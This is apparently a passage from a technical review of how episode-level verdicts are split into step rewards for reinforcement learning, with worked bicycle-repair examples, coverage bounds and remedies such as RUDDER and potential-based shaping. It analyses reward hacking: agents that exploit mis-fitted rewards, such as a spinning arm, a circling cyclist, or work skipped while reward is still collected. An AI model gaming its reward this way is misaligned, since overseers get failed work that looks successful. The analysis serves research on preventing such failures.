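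*Off-policy bias* arises when the critic learns from episodes that several past policies produced. At the last step, the critic's estimate for an action includes the average reward from the earlier steps of episodes that ended with that action. If better policies chose the action more often, the action gets some of the credit for the higher rewards from those earlier steps.

For example, suppose half the stored episodes come from a weak policy that earns 2 points before the last step, and half from a strong policy that earns 8. In the same final state, the weak policy chooses action a 90% of the time, and the strong policy chooses action b 90% of the time. Episodes with action a average 2.6 points from earlier steps, and those with action b average 7.4. The critic therefore overrates b by 4.8 points relative to a. An additive fit avoids this if the score is a sum and the earlier records vary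 enough, because it estimates the earlier steps' rewards separately.

*Fixed point bias* can occur even if all the data come from the current policy. In an appendix, Han and colleagues give an example where each episode has two steps and starts in state A or B with equal probability. In A, the agent chooses between an action worth 0.01, which leads to C, and an action worth 1, which leads to D. In B, its only action is worth −1 and also leads to D. The second step is worth 0, and the agent receives the total after that step.

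The critic gives D a single value, although episodes that reach it from A total 1 and those that reach it from B total −1. If the agent chooses the better action in A with probability p, the average total for episodes through D is (p − 1)/(p + 1). This is −⅓ when p is one half and never more than 0, while C always has a value of 0.01.

The critic learns the value of each action in A from its own estimate for the next state. It therefore assigns a higher value to the action worth 0.01 than to the action worth 1, whatever p is. Even if the agent starts with the best policy, an update based on this critic makes it switch to the worse action. Its average undiscounted total per episode then falls from 0 to −0.495.

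The additive fit is correct in this example because the verdict is an exact sum of step rewards. The episode through A and D totals 1 and the episode through A and C totals 0.01, so the fitted total is 0.99 higher for the better action. The error comes from a critic that has no information about how the agent reached D.

Han and colleagues' remedy is a critic whose input is everything since the last reward. They proved that full optimisation with such a critic never makes the policy worse if rewards are *past-invariant*, meaning that the ranking of two continuations does not depend on what came before. A matching verdict violates this condition because the better second choice depends on the first. In their example, the reward depends on whether two choices differ, and every optimal policy needs memory of the first choice.

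Critics that take long histories as input are hard to train, so Han and colleagues also tried splitting the critic's estimate into one term for the history and another for the current state and action. On simulated robot tasks where the agent received the sum of its rewards once every 20 steps, this version performed nearly as well as a standard agent that received a reward at every step.

But the split is also an additive approximation. In the two-project example, it would give project 1 the same credit at the second step, 2p − 1, whichever project the agent had started on. Han and colleagues accept this possible error because the split makes training easier. The split version also did better than a full-history critic in their tests with rewards that were not sums.

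## Does a small fitting error guarantee a good policy?

Collecting new verdicts after every small policy update is expensive, so an engineer may prefer to fit the step rewards once and let the agent optimise them fully. The engineer must then decide before optimisation whether the fit is good enough. A small fitting error on the judged episodes is not enough to show this, because even step rewards that fit those episodes with zero error can produce a policy that always fails.

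### A perfect fit that misleads

Suppose again that the master passes a bicycle only if the apprentice does both the brakes and the gears carefully. This apprentice does the brakes carefully on half of his jobs, and on half of those he also does the gears carefully. Whenever he has rushed the brakes, he rushes the gears too.

| Brakes | Gears | Share of the data | Verdict | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
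| quick | quick | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| careful | quick | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| careful | careful | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| quick | careful | none | 0 | 1 |

Careful brake work on its own leaves the verdict at 0, so its credit is 0. Careful gear work then raises the verdict to 1, so its credit is 1. These are the only credits that exactly reproduce the three verdicts in the data.

If careful brake work takes any extra effort, the trained agent does only the gears carefully, collects a fitted reward of 1, and fails every inspection. More jobs from the same apprentice would not change the fit. Testing on held-out jobs would not reveal the problem, because those jobs would also never combine careful gear work with careless brake work, the one case the fit gets wrong.

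The same problem can occur when the combination is rare but present. Suppose the apprentice does careful gear work after quick brake work on 1% of all jobs, and rushes both on 49%. The least-squares credits are then about 0.055 for the brakes and 0.93 for the gears. The fit explains 95% of the variance in the verdicts, but its sum for the failing combination is still 0.91. The agent skips careful brake work if it costs more than its credit.

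*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives an experimental parallel, with rewards learned from comparisons between episodes. The reward models predicted held-out preferences about as accurately as the preferences they had trained on, and they had access to every feature that the preferences depended on. Even so, policies trained on the learned rewards did very badly under the true reward. The experimenters ruled out a failure of policy training as the cause. In one case, the learned reward strongly favoured an agent that folded its arm and spun around.

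*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between training and use. Engineers train a reward model on one policy's behaviour, but the optimised policy concentrates on behaviour the model rates highly. An error therefore matters in proportion to how often the new policy encounters it, while ordinary regression weights errors by how common they were in the old data.

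### Coverage of steps and coverage of episodes

*Coverage* describes how well the judged data represent what another policy does. A policy's *per-step coverage* is the largest ratio, across all step records, between how often the policy produces a record and how often the data-collecting policy produced it. *Whole-episode coverage* is the same calculation for complete episodes. The best value of either measure is 1, and larger values are worse.

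If each step record shows only the work done at that step, the policy of quick brakes and careful gears has a per-step coverage of 4. It always does quick brake work, which the discouraged apprentice did half the time (a ratio of 2), and careful gear work, which he did a quarter of the time (a ratio of 4). Its whole-episode coverage is infinite because he never did both on the same job.

Per-step coverage and whole-episode coverage can differ enormously even when nothing is missing from the data. If an apprentice tosses a coin at each of 20 steps to choose between careful and quick work, the policy of always working carefully has a per-step coverage of 2 and a whole-episode coverage of 2²⁰, or about a million.

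### What Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved

Since an overseer judges whole episodes, it would be natural to expect whole-episode coverage to determine how much data a learner needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that per-step coverage is enough if the verdict is additive. They assume that every episode's verdict is a sum of true step rewards and lies between 0 and 1. The learner chooses the step rewards by least squares from a set of candidates that includes the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

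|F(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^{3/2} · √( C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here J(π) is the policy's average verdict and F(π) is its average fitted sum. H is the number of steps in an episode, C(π) is the per-step coverage of π, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of judged episodes. The sign ≲ omits a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound, which approaches zero as n grows.

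An agent that maximises the fitted reward loses at most the error on the best policy plus the error on its own policy. Nobody knows beforehand which policy the agent will choose, so this guarantee needs good coverage of every policy it might choose. Jia and colleagues also analyse cautious methods, which assume the worst about poorly covered policies and need good coverage only of the best policy.

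On this basis, Jia and colleagues argue that learning from totals is not fundamentally much harder than learning from a reward at every step. Their result is less encouraging for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole episode, so per-step coverage is as hard to achieve as whole-episode coverage.

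Even for additive verdicts, the result depends on having a suitable fixed dataset. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that an agent collecting its own data can get stuck where it learns nothing new if it first fits a reward and then uses it to decide where to explore. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the step rewards and the estimates of future reward together.

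Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions, but the rewards depend nonlinearly on d features. Existing methods need a number of episodes that grows roughly with d² if the agent sees the reward at each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total.

### Where the proof needs a sum

The main step in Jia and colleagues' proof is a *change-of-measure lemma*, which turns a bound on the error under one policy into a bound under another. Let f be the error in a single step's reward, fitted minus true, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors over an episode τ. The lemma is

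E_π[f(τ)²] ≲ H³ · C(π) · E_data[f(τ)²]

where E_π and E_data are averages over episodes from the new policy and from the data-collecting policy.

A fit can have a small total error because errors at separate steps cancel, for example when it undervalues early steps and overvalues later ones by the same amount. The result may seem surprising because a new policy might combine the steps so that these errors no longer cancel. The proof rules this out as follows.

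Any state in the middle of an episode divides the total error into the part from before that state and the part from after it. If the data-collecting policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, the two parts are independent given that state. Independent quantities that vary a lot cannot cancel reliably, so if the total is nearly always close to zero, the earlier part must be close to some constant c for that state, and the later part close to −c.

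Each state on the path has its own constant, and the error at a step must be close to the change in the constant from one state to the next. These changes sum to zero over an episode because the constants at the start and end are both zero. This holds even for a path nobody has followed before, as long as each of its steps is common in the data. Some steps may break the pattern, but they must be rare, and the new policy takes them at most C(π) times as often as they occur in the data.

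The argument relies on additivity in its first step, where it splits the error into an earlier and a later part. A conjunctive verdict can't be split this way, because the value of careful gear work depends on the brakes. For the discouraged apprentice, the mean squared error in the data is 0, so if the lemma applied, the error would be 0 under every policy with finite per-step coverage. But the policy of quick brakes and careful gears has a coverage of 4 and an error of 1.

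*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) later proved a similar lemma by handling the total one step at a time, using the difference between the policies at each step. This proof also works only when the total is a sum over steps.

The other condition, that the data-collecting policy chooses from the recorded state alone, is essential too. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the verdict is additive and learning still fails. In bicycle terms, suppose the apprentice always does one of the two tasks carefully and the other quickly, choosing each as the careful one equally often, and every job gets 1 mark. The master might be giving a mark for each careful task or for each quick one. Both explanations fit all the data, but the best policy under one gets no marks under the other.

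In this example, the policy of doing both tasks carefully has a per-step coverage of only 2, but we could never determine which explanation is right by collecting more data. This does not contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the apprentice's gear work depends on his brake work, and the record of the gear step leaves out his brake work.

The discouraged apprentice also breaks this condition, but the failure in his case comes from the verdict not being additive. If it were, the three kinds of job in his data would be enough to predict the fourth correctly. If the record of the gear step included the brake work, the policy's per-step coverage would be infinite, because careful gear work never follows quick brake work in his data. The theorem would then correctly offer no guarantee for that policy.

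In the five-part repair with an expensive wheel, the apprentice did each part independently, so additivity is the only assumption that fails. If the apprentice's success rate on each part is 0.8, the plan of doing the four adjustments and skipping the wheel has a per-step coverage of 5. Even with unlimited data, the fitted step rewards for this plan add up to 0.33, although its verdict is always 0.

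No cleverer method could restore the guarantee for every conjunctive verdict. Ren and Xie proved that, for some tasks with H steps and a per-step coverage of at most 2, any method that learns from n judged episodes can fall short of the best policy by an average of at least

¼ · (1 − n / 2^{H−1})

For example, a lock might have H two-position switches and open at only one setting. Random attempts put each switch in the right position half the time, but on average only one attempt in 2^H opens the lock. With H = 20, the bound stays at or above 1/8 until the learner has more than 262,144 episodes. If the lock instead displayed how many switches were right, 21 suitably varied attempts would be enough to work out the setting.

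### Bounds that hold for any verdict

Two simpler guarantees do not require additivity. If the residual is at most ε in size on every possible episode, including those nobody has judged, the average fitted sum of any policy is within ε of its average verdict. The fit can undervalue the best policy by at most ε and overvalue the agent's policy by at most ε, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward has a policy at most 2ε worse than the best one. Known costs do not affect the argument, because they are the same in both totals.

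An agent can lose almost this much. Suppose a job has two required parts, brakes and gears, and the apprentice in the data does each carefully half the time. Every residual is then 0.25 in size, and each credit is 0.5. If the penalty is 0.4 for careful brake work and 0.51 for careful gear work, the agent does only the brakes carefully, because the credit exceeds the first penalty but not the second. Its net result is −0.4. The complete job would have netted 0.09, so the agent loses 0.49, just under the guaranteed maximum of 0.5.

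This guarantee is weak because judged episodes do not determine ε. In the discouraged apprentice example, every residual in the data is 0, but ε is 1. For a matching verdict, no step rewards can bring ε below 0.5, so the guarantee can at best limit the loss to 1, and no policy can lose more than that when verdicts are 0 or 1.

The other guarantee uses the mean squared residual, which an engineer can estimate from the data:

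average size of residual under π ≤ √( whole-episode coverage of π × mean squared residual in the data )

The reason is easiest to see for a policy that always produces the same episode. If that episode makes up a share P of the data and has a residual e, it contributes Pe² to the mean squared residual M. The size of e is therefore at most √(M/P), where 1/P is the policy's whole-episode coverage. When the failing combination makes up 1% of the apprentice's jobs, M is 0.0091 and the coverage is 100, so the bound is 0.95. The actual error is 0.91.

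In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a somewhat tighter version of the bound for reward models that score whole responses from a language model. They use the square root of the average squared ratio between the two policies' frequencies instead of the largest ratio. They don't assume that the true reward is a sum, but they need this coefficient to be finite. The coefficient also covers a change in the mix of tasks, such as when a workshop starts to receive more old bicycles.

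Zhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for learning from comparisons between episodes, where rewards can depend on the whole episode. Their method's loss grows no faster than the square root of whole-episode coverage.

These bounds quickly become too weak to use as tasks get longer. In the example with 20 coin tosses, the mean squared residual would have to be about 10⁻⁸ to guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 for the policy of always working carefully.

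Good coverage also cannot help if the feedback rates something that should not be added up. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent moves among three states. State 1 gives no reward, and attempts to move from it to state 2 only sometimes succeed. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to state 3, which gives a positive reward and returns the agent to state 1. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states.

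The feedback in this example reflects each state's long-term prospects, so the reward that fits it best is the state's long-term value plus a constant. Suppose the prize is 2 and an attempt to leave state 1 succeeds 10% of the time. If state 1 has a fitted reward of 0, then state 2 has 0.83 and state 3 has 1.92. Cycling through the states earns an average fitted reward of 0.23 per step, but staying in state 2 earns 0.83. The agent therefore stays in state 2 and loses 1 at every step, although cycling would have earned a true average of 0.08 per step.

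The learned reward exactly minimises its loss, and the comparisons connect all the states. A larger prize would not help, because it would also raise the value of state 2. Jia and colleagues prove that a similar failure can occur when an engineer rewards each action with the total reward expected to follow it.

### A test with twelve verdicts

An overseer cannot tell from the fitting error whether a verdict is additive, but can test this by staging a few episodes. For a bicycle with ten parts, the master judges one complete job, ten jobs that each have one part missing, and one job with every part missing. The *single loss* for a part is how much the verdict drops when only that part is missing. The *total loss* is how much it drops when every part is missing. If the verdict is additive, the ten single losses add up to the total loss.

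| Verdict | Sum of single losses | Total loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each part done | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All ten parts required | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Any one part is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 if complete, 0.9 with one part missing, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exposing a problem in this way takes at least twelve verdicts. An additive fit to ten parts has eleven unknowns (a constant and ten credits), so it can match the first eleven verdicts whatever they are. If all ten parts are required, the fit gives each part a credit of 1 and predicts −9 for the untouched bicycle, but the twelfth verdict is 0.

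The difference between the two losses also limits how closely any step rewards can fit the verdicts. For two parts, this difference equals the interaction between them. For ten parts, it is nine times the complete job's verdict, minus the ten verdicts with one part missing, plus the verdict with everything missing. As in the two-step case, combining the residuals with the same weights must give the difference. The absolute values of the weights for ten parts sum to 20, so at least one residual must be at least one twentieth as large as the difference.

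For the conjunctive verdict, the lowest largest residual that step rewards can achieve is 9/20, or 0.45. Even then, the 2ε guarantee only limits the loss to 0.9, on a verdict that never exceeds 1. Twelve verdicts are therefore enough to show that no additive fit, from any data, can give a useful guarantee of this kind.

The test applies only to fairly consistent verdicts, because it counts the verdict on the complete job nine times, which magnifies any random variation in that verdict. If each verdict has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.96. Judging the complete job nine times and averaging the verdicts reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.45.

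The difference can be zero even when the verdict is not additive, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel. Ten parts can interact in 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the test measures only the sum of all these interactions, starting from the complete job. Suppose half the verdict depends on a brake lever and a brake cable that are useless without each other, and the other half on having at least one of two lights. Removing each part alone from the complete job loses 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to the total loss of 1, although both halves contain an interaction.

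The test also misses the case in the last row of the table, where the master tolerates one fault but not two. A job with two parts missing gets 0, but an additive fit to the twelve verdicts predicts 0.8. An agent that gains by skipping parts would have good reason to leave out several. Judging all 45 jobs with two parts missing would measure the interaction between every pair of parts near the complete job, though judging just one of them would reveal this master's rule.

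The test can also understate an interaction. When any one part is enough, the difference is only −1, because removing a single part from a complete job changes nothing. Adding each part on its own to the untouched bicycle instead gives ten separate gains of 1, while adding all ten together also gives a gain of only 1.

The twelve verdicts also don't test whether the order of the steps matters, since every staged job can follow the same order. To test that, the overseer has to judge the same steps in a different order. When verdicts depend on whether choices match, each staged job should replace a choice with its alternative instead of leaving it out. If ten components must all follow the same standard, switching any one of them alone to another standard loses 1. These ten separate losses add up to 10, but switching all ten components together loses nothing.

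An overseer who can get one more verdict should use it on the episode that the trained agent plans to produce. An agent trained on the discouraged apprentice's data plans a bicycle with the brakes done quickly and the gears done carefully, and the master would fail it.

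## Which changes remove the distortion, and what do they cost?

If the overseer's verdicts are not additive, the engineer can divide them among the steps differently or change what the agent trains on. Two popular alternatives to least squares, averaging and random sampling, keep the distortion. The methods that remove it require additional information, such as the history of the episode, a verdict on every training episode, or knowledge of the overseer's rule.

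### Averaging the verdicts

The simplest alternative uses no regression. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, rescale all episode scores to run from 0 to 1, then reward each step with the average score of the past episodes that contain it. In effect, every step in an episode gets an equal share of the credit, which they consider natural when nobody knows which steps mattered.

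Suppose again that a job passes only if both the brakes and the gears are right, and that the apprentice does the brakes carefully with probability p and, independently, the gears carefully with probability q. Averaging then gives careful brake work a credit of q and careful gear work a credit of p. These are the same credits the additive fit gives, so averaging has the same distortions.

When the steps are not independent, averaging can be wrong even if the verdict is a sum. Suppose the master gives marks again, and careful work is really worth 4 marks more than quick work on the brakes and 2 marks more on the gears. The apprentice does both tasks carefully on 40% of jobs, both quickly on 40%, only the brakes carefully on 10%, and only the gears carefully on 10%. Jobs with careful brake work average 8.6 marks and jobs with quick brake work average 3.4, so averaging gives careful brake work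 a credit of 5.2. It gives careful gear work a credit of 4.4. Each task gets some of the credit for the other because the apprentice tends to do both carefully or both quickly. Least squares would recover 4 and 2 exactly.

An appendix to the paper works through a two-step task whose four episodes score 1, 3, 1 and 1, which amounts to a conjunctive verdict worth 2 points plus a constant of 1. If all four episodes are equally common, each of the two right actions gets a credit of 1. If the best episode makes up 70% of the data and the others 10% each, the credit rises to 1.75, whereas least squares would give 1.27 on the same data. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that an unfortunate data-collecting policy could lead the agent to learn unintended behaviour.

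Under averaging, an agent that can choose when to stop may also gain by adding useless steps, because the rescaled rewards are never negative.

### Sampling part of each episode

Ren and colleagues' randomised return decomposition lies between averaging and least squares. Their method predicts the verdict from a random set I of K steps out of the episode's T steps, and scales up the sum to make up for the missing ones. It minimises the average of

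( Y − (T/K) Σ r(xₜ) )²

where the sum covers only the steps in I. The penalty that this adds to the ordinary squared error is the average over episodes of

T² · Var(r) · (T − K) / (K(T − 1))

Here Var(r) is the variance of the step rewards within one episode. The penalty shrinks as K grows. When K is 1, the method is averaging, with every reward divided by T. When K equals T, the penalty disappears and the method is least squares.

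The effect on credit is simple if the steps are independent in the data and each has its own record. Let c be the credit for a choice, c* its least-squares credit, and v the variance of the choice. The part of the loss that depends on c is

v(c² − 2c·c*) + v·c²·(T − K)/K

which is smallest at c = c*·K/T. Sampling three steps out of five therefore gives every action three fifths of its least-squares credit.

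In the five-part bicycle repair, an apprentice with a success rate of 0.9 produces a least-squares credit of 0.66 for each part. Sampling four steps reduces this to 0.52, which still exceeds the wheel's cost of 0.5. Sampling three reduces it to 0.39, so the agent skips the wheel. Multiplying the rewards by T/K would undo the shrinkage, but it would only restore the additive fit.

### Paying for changes in the prediction

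Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network, which keeps a memory as it reads a sequence, to predict the final score after every step. Each step then earns the change in the prediction. If Vₜ is the expected verdict given the history up to step t, assuming that the data-collecting policy finishes the episode, the reward for step t is

Rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Suppose the apprentice does the brakes carefully half the time and, independently, the gears carefully half the time. Before the job starts, the expected verdict is 0.25. Careful brake work raises it to 0.5, and quick brake work lowers it to 0. After careful brake work, the verdict depends on the gear work, so the prediction moves from 0.5 to 1 or 0. After quick brake work, the job has already failed, so the gear work earns nothing.

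| Brakes | Gears | Reward for brakes | Reward for gears | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| careful | quick | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| quick | careful | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| quick | quick | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The total is always the verdict minus 0.25, because the prediction after the brakes is added once and subtracted once. Subtracting the same constant from every episode's verdict cannot change which policy is best. This works for any verdict, including the matching verdict of the two projects. With the data that misled the additive fit, starting on project 1 earns −0.04 and starting on project 2 earns +0.06, but the episode totals 0.51 after finishing the same project and −0.49 after switching projects, whichever project came first.

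The credit for every step except the last still depends on who collected the data. Careful brake work generally earns q more than quick brake work, as in the additive fit. Careful gear work, the last step, earns 1 after careful brake work and 0 after quick brake work, whatever the apprentice's habits.

This matters because *RUDDER* aims to make the expected future reward zero, so that an agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. That judgement is correct only for the policy whose rewards were predicted. Suppose the wheel comes first in the five-part repair and the apprentice in the data succeeds at each part with probability 0.8. Rebuilding the wheel earns a credit of 0.41 but costs 0.5, so an agent that considers only immediate rewards skips it. No other part can then earn anything, so the agent does no work. If it added up all the rewards and costs instead, it would finish the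 job and net 0.1.

The network's predictions will contain errors, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues add a final reward equal to the verdict minus the sum of the earlier rewards. With this correction, even a bad predictor leaves the best policy unchanged. Without it, the agent's total reward would be the network's prediction for the finished job, and the agent could gain reward from jobs that the network overrates.

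Prediction errors partway through an episode can still create spurious rewards, which slow learning. The paper uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, partly because its consecutive predictions share a memory, so many of their errors cancel when one is subtracted from the next. It also warns that LSTMs take extra time to train and perform poorly on very long sequences.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for coding agents. The changes in expected outcome add up exactly to the actual outcome minus the outcome expected before the agent started. This does not conflict with the interaction test, because each change depends on everything that came before it. The theorem assumes that the log determines what the agent sees, that the randomness in the agent's choices is independent of everything else, and that the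 environment can repeat its responses.

The individual terms can be hard to measure even when their sum is exact. He and colleagues restarted an agent from 190 points in 38 tasks and ran eight continuations from each point, but the contributions were too weak for them to locate the responsible steps. The bicycle example shows why. With eight continuations from each point, the +0.25 for careful brake work would have a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the value itself. Reducing that error to 0.025 would take about 700 continuations from each point.

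### What happens if the history is averaged out

Many learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. An engineer might therefore average the rewards in the table over the histories that lead to each record, but this brings back the additive credits. Careful gear work earns +0.5 after careful brake work and 0 after quick brake work, which averages to +0.25. Quick gear work averages −0.25. Careful gear work is then credited with 0.5 more than quick gear work in every job, including jobs that the brake work has already ruined.

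*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes this averaging step in its method, Diaster. Diaster cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a recurrent network so that its values for the two pieces add up to the verdict. The network's value for the whole episode must also equal the verdict. A step's reward is the increase in value when that step is added to the piece before it, averaged over the histories that lead to the same state.

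Lin and colleagues point out that a piece's value does not have to be a sum over its steps, which makes the method more flexible than ordinary least squares. But their guarantee of a nearly optimal policy assumes that the verdict is a sum of step rewards. The proof separates the rewards before the current state from those after it, so that the earlier rewards drop out when actions are compared, but a conjunctive verdict cannot be separated this way.

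For the job with brakes and gears, *Diaster* gives exactly the additive fit, given unlimited data and independent steps. The best values for the two one-step pieces are the least-squares rewards, and the averaging removes whatever the network learned about the combination.

The paper also proves that the average total of the step rewards equals the average verdict. This holds without the additive assumption, but only for the policy that produced the rewards. The additive fit also has this property, which does not stop a new policy from collecting reward for unfinished work.

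### Adding memory to the step record

An engineer can add the relevant part of the history to each step record instead of averaging it out. In the key-and-door task, once the record includes whether the agent has the key, the additive fit assigns a reward of 1 to opening the door with the key and 0 to everything else. All four residuals are then zero, no matter how often the policy that collected the data fetched the key.

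The small programs in *Reward Machines* keep this kind of memory. Each one has rules for moving between internal states and a reward for each move. A machine for the bicycle needs two states, "no mistakes so far" and "something is wrong". The letter task needs more states, because the machine must track whether the agent has fetched the key, opened the door with it, and posted the letter.

The engineer has to know what to record. For a bicycle with ten required parts, one bit is enough if the engineer knows that any mistake means failure. Otherwise the record might have to show which parts the apprentice did correctly, and so have 1,024 possible values. A recurrent network can learn what to record from the verdicts, but it needs enough varied episodes to do so.

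Adding memory does not fill gaps in the data. For example, the discouraged apprentice never combined quick brakes with careful gears. If the gear record included how the brakes were done, a lookup table would at least have an empty entry for that combination, while a neural network would guess a value.

An exact fit may also give the reward too late to help much. If the record of the gear step includes the brakes, the fit can assign the whole verdict to the gear step or reward careful brake work when it happens, with zero error either way. The agent's policy also needs this memory, as does its critic if it has one.

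### Keeping the verdict as the final reward

Another option is to keep the distorted step rewards as hints but make sure they cannot affect the final total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

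F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra rewards in an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The route between them makes no difference. Other kinds of extra reward can change which policy is best.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known failure in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. A potential-based reward would have penalized the cyclist for moving away, so a full circle would have earned no net reward.

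The rewards from *RUDDER* fit this scheme if the potential can depend on the history. The potential is the predicted verdict during the job and 0 at the end, and the verdict is still added as a reward at the end. The brake step then earns V₁ − V₀, and the gear step earns Y − V₁, as in the table above. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that learning with ordinary shaping can remain very slow because the original reward still arrives at the end. How much of the delay remains depends on how well the potential predicts the verdict.

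Forbes and colleagues proved that almost any step reward can be made safe in this way, as long as it does not depend on the agent's future actions. The additive fit meets this condition. Without discounting, the agent receives the step rewards as usual until the last step, when their sum is subtracted.

Suppose the inspection is the last step of the five-part repair, and the apprentice in the data had a success rate of 0.8. An agent that does the four adjustments and skips the wheel collects 1.64 in credit, loses it at the inspection, and ends at −0.4 after costs. The complete job nets +0.1, so it is the best plan again. The same change corrects the optimum in the two-project and key-and-door examples, even though the fitted rewards favor the wrong actions.

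If the agent keeps its credit at the end of the episode and also receives the verdict, the total can still mislead it. For example, if the wheel cost 0.7 instead of 0.5, the full repair would cost 1.1, more than the 1 for a pass, and would not be worth doing. But with 2.05 in credit as well, the agent would appear to gain 1.95 by doing it.

The main drawback is that the overseer must now judge every training episode. The overseer could instead judge a random tenth of them, and the engineer could multiply those verdicts by ten and give the other episodes a final reward of zero. The average would stay correct, but at a pass rate of one half, the variance of the final reward would be 19 times as high as when every episode is judged.

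The correct optimum may also be hard to reach. Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in cancelling the hints' rewards late, because the agent can follow the hints for a while before it learns that they add nothing to the total reward. If the hints are misleading, the same delay keeps the agent on the wrong path for longer.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found serious practical problems in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and few points. When a penalty at the end of the episode cancelled all of an agent's bonuses, the agent never scored a point. These bonuses were for exploring and were not fitted to verdicts. With discounting, cancelling a bonus from early in the episode requires a larger penalty at the end. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty after 1,000 steps would be about 23,000 times the original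 bonus.

Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but the agent still scored less than one that kept its bonuses. A third method reduced the bonuses to zero over the first half of training, and scores fell sharply as the bonuses approached zero. The paper's own method changes a bonus only if the agent's critic estimates that the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse. One version outscored the agent that kept its bonuses. This method depends on the critic's estimates, which are poor early in training, so the best version phased in the corrections.

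### Replacing the sum with a product or a minimum

If the engineer knows that every part is required, the reward model can multiply step scores instead of adding them. Careful work scores 1 and quick work scores 0, so the product is 1 only when every part is done carefully. Taking the lowest step score gives the same result. Both methods match the conjunctive verdict exactly, whatever the apprentice's success rates were.

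Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the agent cannot train on a product directly. Nägele and colleagues solve this by rewarding each step with the change in the overall score. For a product, the agent tracks the running product h, which starts at 1, and the reward for each step is the new value of h minus the old one. The rewards therefore always sum to the verdict minus 1. In the bicycle repair, careful work gets a reward of 0, the first careless part gets −1, and later parts cannot change the total.

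When the objective is the minimum score, the agent remembers the lowest score so far. The first step's reward is its score. Each later step's reward is 0 unless it sets a new low, in which case the reward is the new low minus the old one. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 give rewards of 0.9, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the minimum of 0.4. Nägele and colleagues proved that the average total reward under any policy equals the average of the original objective, provided the policy can use the remembered value. For the product, they measure changes from a starting value of 1, which shifts every total by the same amount.

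These rewards fix the five-part example. Before costs, the complete job totals 0 and every other job totals −1, so after costs a complete job scores 0.1 more than doing nothing. Unlike the prediction-based rewards, these rewards do not depend on the apprentice who supplied the data. They are the rewards that *RUDDER* would give if that apprentice never made a mistake.

But a product or a minimum restricts how step rewards combine as much as a sum does. The table shows which forms can exactly reproduce the verdicts from the interaction test.

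| Verdict | Sum | Product | Minimum | Sum, with the first choice in the second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The master's marks | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both parts required | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The choices must match | no | no | no | yes |
| One success is enough | no | no | no | yes |

A product of step scores cannot fit the matching verdict. Both matching pairs must score 1, so none of the four step scores can be zero, which means the mixed pairs cannot score zero. In the key-and-door task, a product can fit the verdict only if the record includes the step number, because multiplication gives the same result in either order.

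Multiplying step scores also compounds small errors. If the model scores each careful step at 0.99 instead of 1, an episode of 100 careful steps scores only 0.37. Taking the minimum instead avoids this, but each verdict then mostly changes the score of the step that the model already scores lowest.

The right formula does not make up for missing data. For the discouraged apprentice, multiplying scores between 0 and 1 fits every verdict if careful work scores 1 and quick gear work scores 0. Quick brake work can have any score because it never occurred with careful gear work, so the bicycle with bad brakes could still get full marks.

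A correct product also gives the agent less reward to learn from than the additive fit does. Once the agent has made a mistake, nothing it does later in the episode earns any reward, so an agent that nearly always gets the first part wrong learns almost nothing about the other parts.

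## What have experiments in control and robotics measured?

Hand calculations prove that an additive fit can lead an agent to a plan that always fails. They do not show how often this happens when a neural network learns the step rewards and a simulated robot trains on them. Experiments give good evidence that additive models predict history-dependent verdicts badly, but much weaker evidence about how agents trained on those models perform.

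### Predicting verdicts without memory

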